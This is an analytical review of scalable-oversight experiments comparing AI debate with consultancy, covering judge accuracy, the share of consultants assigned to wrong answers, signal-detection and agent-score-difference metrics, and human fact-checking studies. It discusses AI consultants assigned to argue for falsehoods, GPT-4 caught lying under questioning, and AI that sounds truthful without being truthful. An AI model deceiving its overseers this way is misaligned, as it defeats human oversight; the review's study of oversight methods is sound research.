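Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, act as both debaters and judges. They also ran sessions in which GPT-4 made the arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of story questions, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing both sides. Their main test had 21 human judges, 47 questions and 953 judgements. In both experiments, consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, or the researchers weighted the results as if they had.

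| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

The first two rows come from the same pool of judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Accuracy was therefore higher with GPT-4 because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers, rather than because the judges performed better.

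Both teams also read the sessions that judges got wrong. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of these cases, and the judge had been inattentive in 25%. A mistake could have several causes. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Even a perfectly attentive judge would probably have reached the wrong answer in some of these sessions.

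Consultancy also looks worse under the judges' own scoring rule than it does under accuracy. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 74% of human consultancies, but their average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have got by saying 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the 1.24 points lost. The rest comes from wrong answers that judges gave with high confidence, which accuracy counts the same as hesitant ones.

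In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges and extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. But the researchers warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline when the consultant is wrong half the time.

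### How often the consultant is wrong

If a share w of consultants argue for the wrong answer, then

consultancy accuracy = (1 − w) × accuracy with a right consultant + w × accuracy with a wrong consultant

The experimenter chooses w. Debate has no equivalent, because one debater always has the right answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published enough data to show how much this choice matters. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges were right in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies. The published counts imply that judges in consultancies were right 83.9% of the time when the consultant was right and 37.4% of the time when it was wrong. The table keeps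 those two rates fixed and changes only w.

| Consultants who are wrong | Consultancy | Debate | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.7% | 70.1% | Debate, by 9.4 points |
| 30% | 70.0% | 70.1% | About equal |
| 25% | 72.3% | 70.1% | Consultancy, by 2.2 points |
| 10% | 79.3% | 70.1% | Consultancy, by 9.2 points |

The judges are equally skilled in every row. When the consultant is wrong 10% of the time, judges are much more accurate with consultancy than with debate, but a judge who always believed the consultant would be even more accurate, at 90%.

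The fixed rates are a simplification. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, and an AI's own errors may be harder to spot than the ones an experimenter assigns to it. Kenton and colleagues found evidence for this second effect using open consultancy, a variant in which the AI argues for the answer it believes. Judges did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when it had been assigned one, perhaps because an AI tends to get the harder questions wrong.

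Even so, the reversal appeared in their data. The AI chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. On those questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the AI chose and the other argues against it. But when the AI chose wrongly, judges did much better with debate.

A good argument for the even split is that Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case, a stand-in for an AI that has learned to sound truthful without being truthful. The honesty of current systems is weak evidence about that danger. But a result from the worst case doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary AI assistant. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) knew of no published experiment in which any oversight procedure had beaten open consultancy with human judges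 and a modern frontier model.

### What each procedure tells the judge

Debate may also lead to higher accuracy because it gives the judge more useful information: a case for each answer, rather than for only one as in consultancy. The quantity of text does not explain debate's advantage. Khan and colleagues limited every transcript to 900 words to try to make the procedures comparable, and in Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultancies revealed more of the story than debates did (5.8% compared with 3.5%).

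Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. If a judge can separate right arguments from wrong ones with a discrimination of d' when they come one at a time, then the same judge should pick the better of two opposing arguments with probability

Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ converts standard deviations into a proportion. This assumes that the two arguments vary independently in how convincing they are, which is only partly true of debaters who answer each other.

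In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges accepted 40% of wrong arguments and, if consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, about 88% of right ones. That gives a d' of 1.43 and a predicted debate accuracy of 84%, which matches the observed accuracy. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, the predicted accuracy is at least 86%, and the observed accuracy was 88%. Debate's ten-point lead in both experiments is therefore about what we would expect if judges were no better at evaluating an argument in debate than in consultancy.

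The calculation fails for GPT-4's arguments in the earlier experiment, where it predicts 89% but the judges scored 78%. Judges had often caught GPT-4 lying by questioning it, and the GPT-4 debaters rarely engaged with each other's points. The close matches elsewhere may be partly luck, since there were only 96 human consultancies. If the explanation is right, debate is still valuable, because an organisation that uses it would get more right answers. But the higher score would come from the procedure and would not show that the judges had become more skilled.

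Giving judges other information can also make a procedure look useless. In earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on similar questions. The judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, so they may have learned more from it than from the debaters. Michael and colleagues consider the two sets of experiments too different in design to compare their accuracies.

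### The choice of baseline

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 88% of debates. The size of the improvement depends on what one compares this with.

| Compared with | Accuracy | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who saw only the question and answers | 60% | 28 points |
| Judges who questioned a consultant | 78% | 10 points |
| People who could read the whole story | at least 89% | none |

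The first comparison mostly shows that people answer better when they have information about the story. The last shows how far debate closed the knowledge gap, although the 89% comes from different people in a different study. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges also did best when they read the text themselves. Judges with the same information as the debaters did little or no better with debate than when answering alone, and the weakest judge did worse.

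*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with judging from the AI's answer alone, on tasks where that answer can be verified. The answer-only condition shows how much the arguments help the judge beyond knowing the stronger model's answer.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, reject judge accuracy as a way to compare oversight procedures. They give the example of a procedure they call OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a set of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would give judge accuracy above 90% without any oversight.

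Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by lying:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer when the AI argues for that. The two need not add up to 1, because they describe separate sessions. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes the AI completely in both cases.

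ASD's inventors want to know whether a procedure would reward honesty if developers used the judge's verdicts to train an AI, and ASD suits that question. It also does not depend on how often the consultant is wrong (w). If we treat the share of Rahman and colleagues' judges who sided with each argument as a probability, ASD is about 0.29 for consultancy and 0.85 for debate. ASD also allows a fairer baseline, because it can be calculated for judges who answer without hearing any argument.

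However, ASD is not a measure of overseer skill, because it mixes how well the judge separates truth from lies (discrimination) with how readily the judge believes the AI (response bias). Suppose the judge in the first example becomes more suspicious and now needs four times as much evidence to be convinced. The odds that the AI is right fall from 4:1 to 1:1 when it tells the truth, and from 1.5:1 to 0.375:1 when it lies. The probabilities become 0.50 and 0.27, and the ASD doubles to 0.61. The judge separates truth from lies no better than before, because the ratio between the two odds is the same.

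This measure also leaves out how often the judge reaches the right answer in practice, which depends on how often the AI chooses to lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues offer a separate measure for that, the expected judge score. Both measures require the experimenter to instruct a model to argue for the truth or for a falsehood, and a model told to lie may do so less skilfully than one with its own reasons for lying.

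The first test used only 100 mathematics questions and one AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. Debate had the highest ASD, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The test had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would also do worse after questioning a consultant.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include the judge's own mistakes in a model where a person accepts an AI's claim only after it passes a series of checks. Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule meets all 200 requirements, but the schedule breaks 10 of them. If the person checks 45 requirements at random and makes no mistakes, they will still accept the schedule about 10% of the time. But if the person wrongly fails 1% of the requirements that are met, a perfect schedule will pass all 45 checks only 64% of the time. A study that reported only overall accuracy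 would not show whether its errors came from too few checks or from careless checking. Zhang and colleagues tested their ideas on AI models, not people, so nobody has yet measured the human error rates that the theory depends on.

### Fact-checkers who ignored a debate, or seemed to

*Human-AI Complementarity* reports an experiment in which online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine groups of about 70 people each saw different parts of this output, while another group worked without it. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where its verdict was right 60.5% of the time.

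| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly lower than without help |
| Search results only | no significant change | no significant change |
| Two opposing arguments (debate) | no significant change | no significant change |

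Only search results with selected evidence significantly improved accuracy overall. The other overall results were flat, but for different reasons.

When people saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict, they did about 15 points better on sentences where the AI was right and worse on the others. A fall of 22 or 23 points on those other sentences would be enough to cancel the gain. The flat total therefore doesn't show that people relied too much on the AI.

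The debate group was near the unaided level in both columns, so gains when the AI was right were not being cancelled out by losses when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the debate, which is plausible, but the two columns can't establish it. The arguments might have moved some people from wrong answers to right ones and just as many from right to wrong. The experiment could not detect such switches because each person worked in only one condition and gave no answer before seeing the debate. The estimate for when the AI was right is also imprecise, as the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 4.

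A positive control could help distinguish these explanations. If an experimenter added a fact that settles the question to some of the debates and accuracy still didn't rise, people probably weren't reading the debates. Search results alone may have failed to raise accuracy simply because the unaided group could also search the web.

The debate also differed from those in the story experiments. It consisted of two complete fact-checking reports, one for each verdict, and the AI systems did not respond to each other or to the person. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about debates in which the judge can ask questions.

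The selected evidence looks like a real aid to judgement. If an answer that matches the AI's verdict counts as accepting it, d' rose from 0.86 without help to 1.18 with the evidence. (The people without help never saw the verdict, so their d' reflects only how well they checked the sentences themselves.)

Workers in a later round were more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. The evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences (p = 0.647), and the full report with verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate. A null result for an aid may therefore apply only to people at one level of experience.

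### What people do with arguments for both sides

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and told participants it was usually but not always right. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so few participants could answer them unaided.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001).

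The overall difference was small mainly because these questions were rare. Each person saw only one, so a 16-point improvement on them would add only 4 points to the total, which is about the difference observed. People in this group also moved less towards the AI's answer in general, so part of the benefit may come from greater scepticism. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the questions that the AI got right, which is some evidence of better judgement. But they had not planned the analysis of wrong answers in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

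They also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer this time. Four people seem to have clicked on the opposite of what they meant, one used a forbidden source, one already knew the answer, and six had learned nothing useful from the AI. In 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. So only 56% of the 72 conversations show the kind of oversight the experiment was meant to measure.

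The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19).

The list probably didn't help. The published averages imply a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1 points for its effect, which rules out all but a tiny gain. Splitting the results by whether the AI was correct shows no benefit either. Both groups moved equally towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, and the people with the list moved towards it slightly less when it was right. They may have followed the list but spent time on poor leads, as experts thought only about 40% of the list's questions would help a non-expert.

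Yet the experiment may be weak evidence of how well people can check an AI, because their scores stayed so close to the 75% they would have got by copying all its answers. Individual scores had a standard deviation of only 4 points without the list and 6 with it. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers. Seeing an answer first seems to have drawn people with different abilities towards the same score, although ten people are too few to be sure.

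Participants also became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. Someone who verifies three true statements in a wrong answer may then trust its conclusion.

### A human experiment from 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). These percentages are consistent with an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92. With so few answers, the true improvement could be small or very large. Because judges were compared with their own earlier answers, the gain includes the effect of any facts they learned from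 the debaters. It does not show that debate is better than a short factual briefing, or that people became better at recognising bad arguments.

A test on related subtopics comes closer to measuring a lasting gain in skill or knowledge. Accuracy on this test rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which corresponds to only seven more right answers out of 89, and the p-value is 1.0. The paper presents this rise as a benefit that carries over, but the experiment provides no good evidence of transfer, though it was too small to rule it out. To find out whether judging debates trains people, an experimenter could have one group judge a series of debates and another read the same facts without the arguments, then compare the two groups' d' on new debates about unfamiliar subjects.
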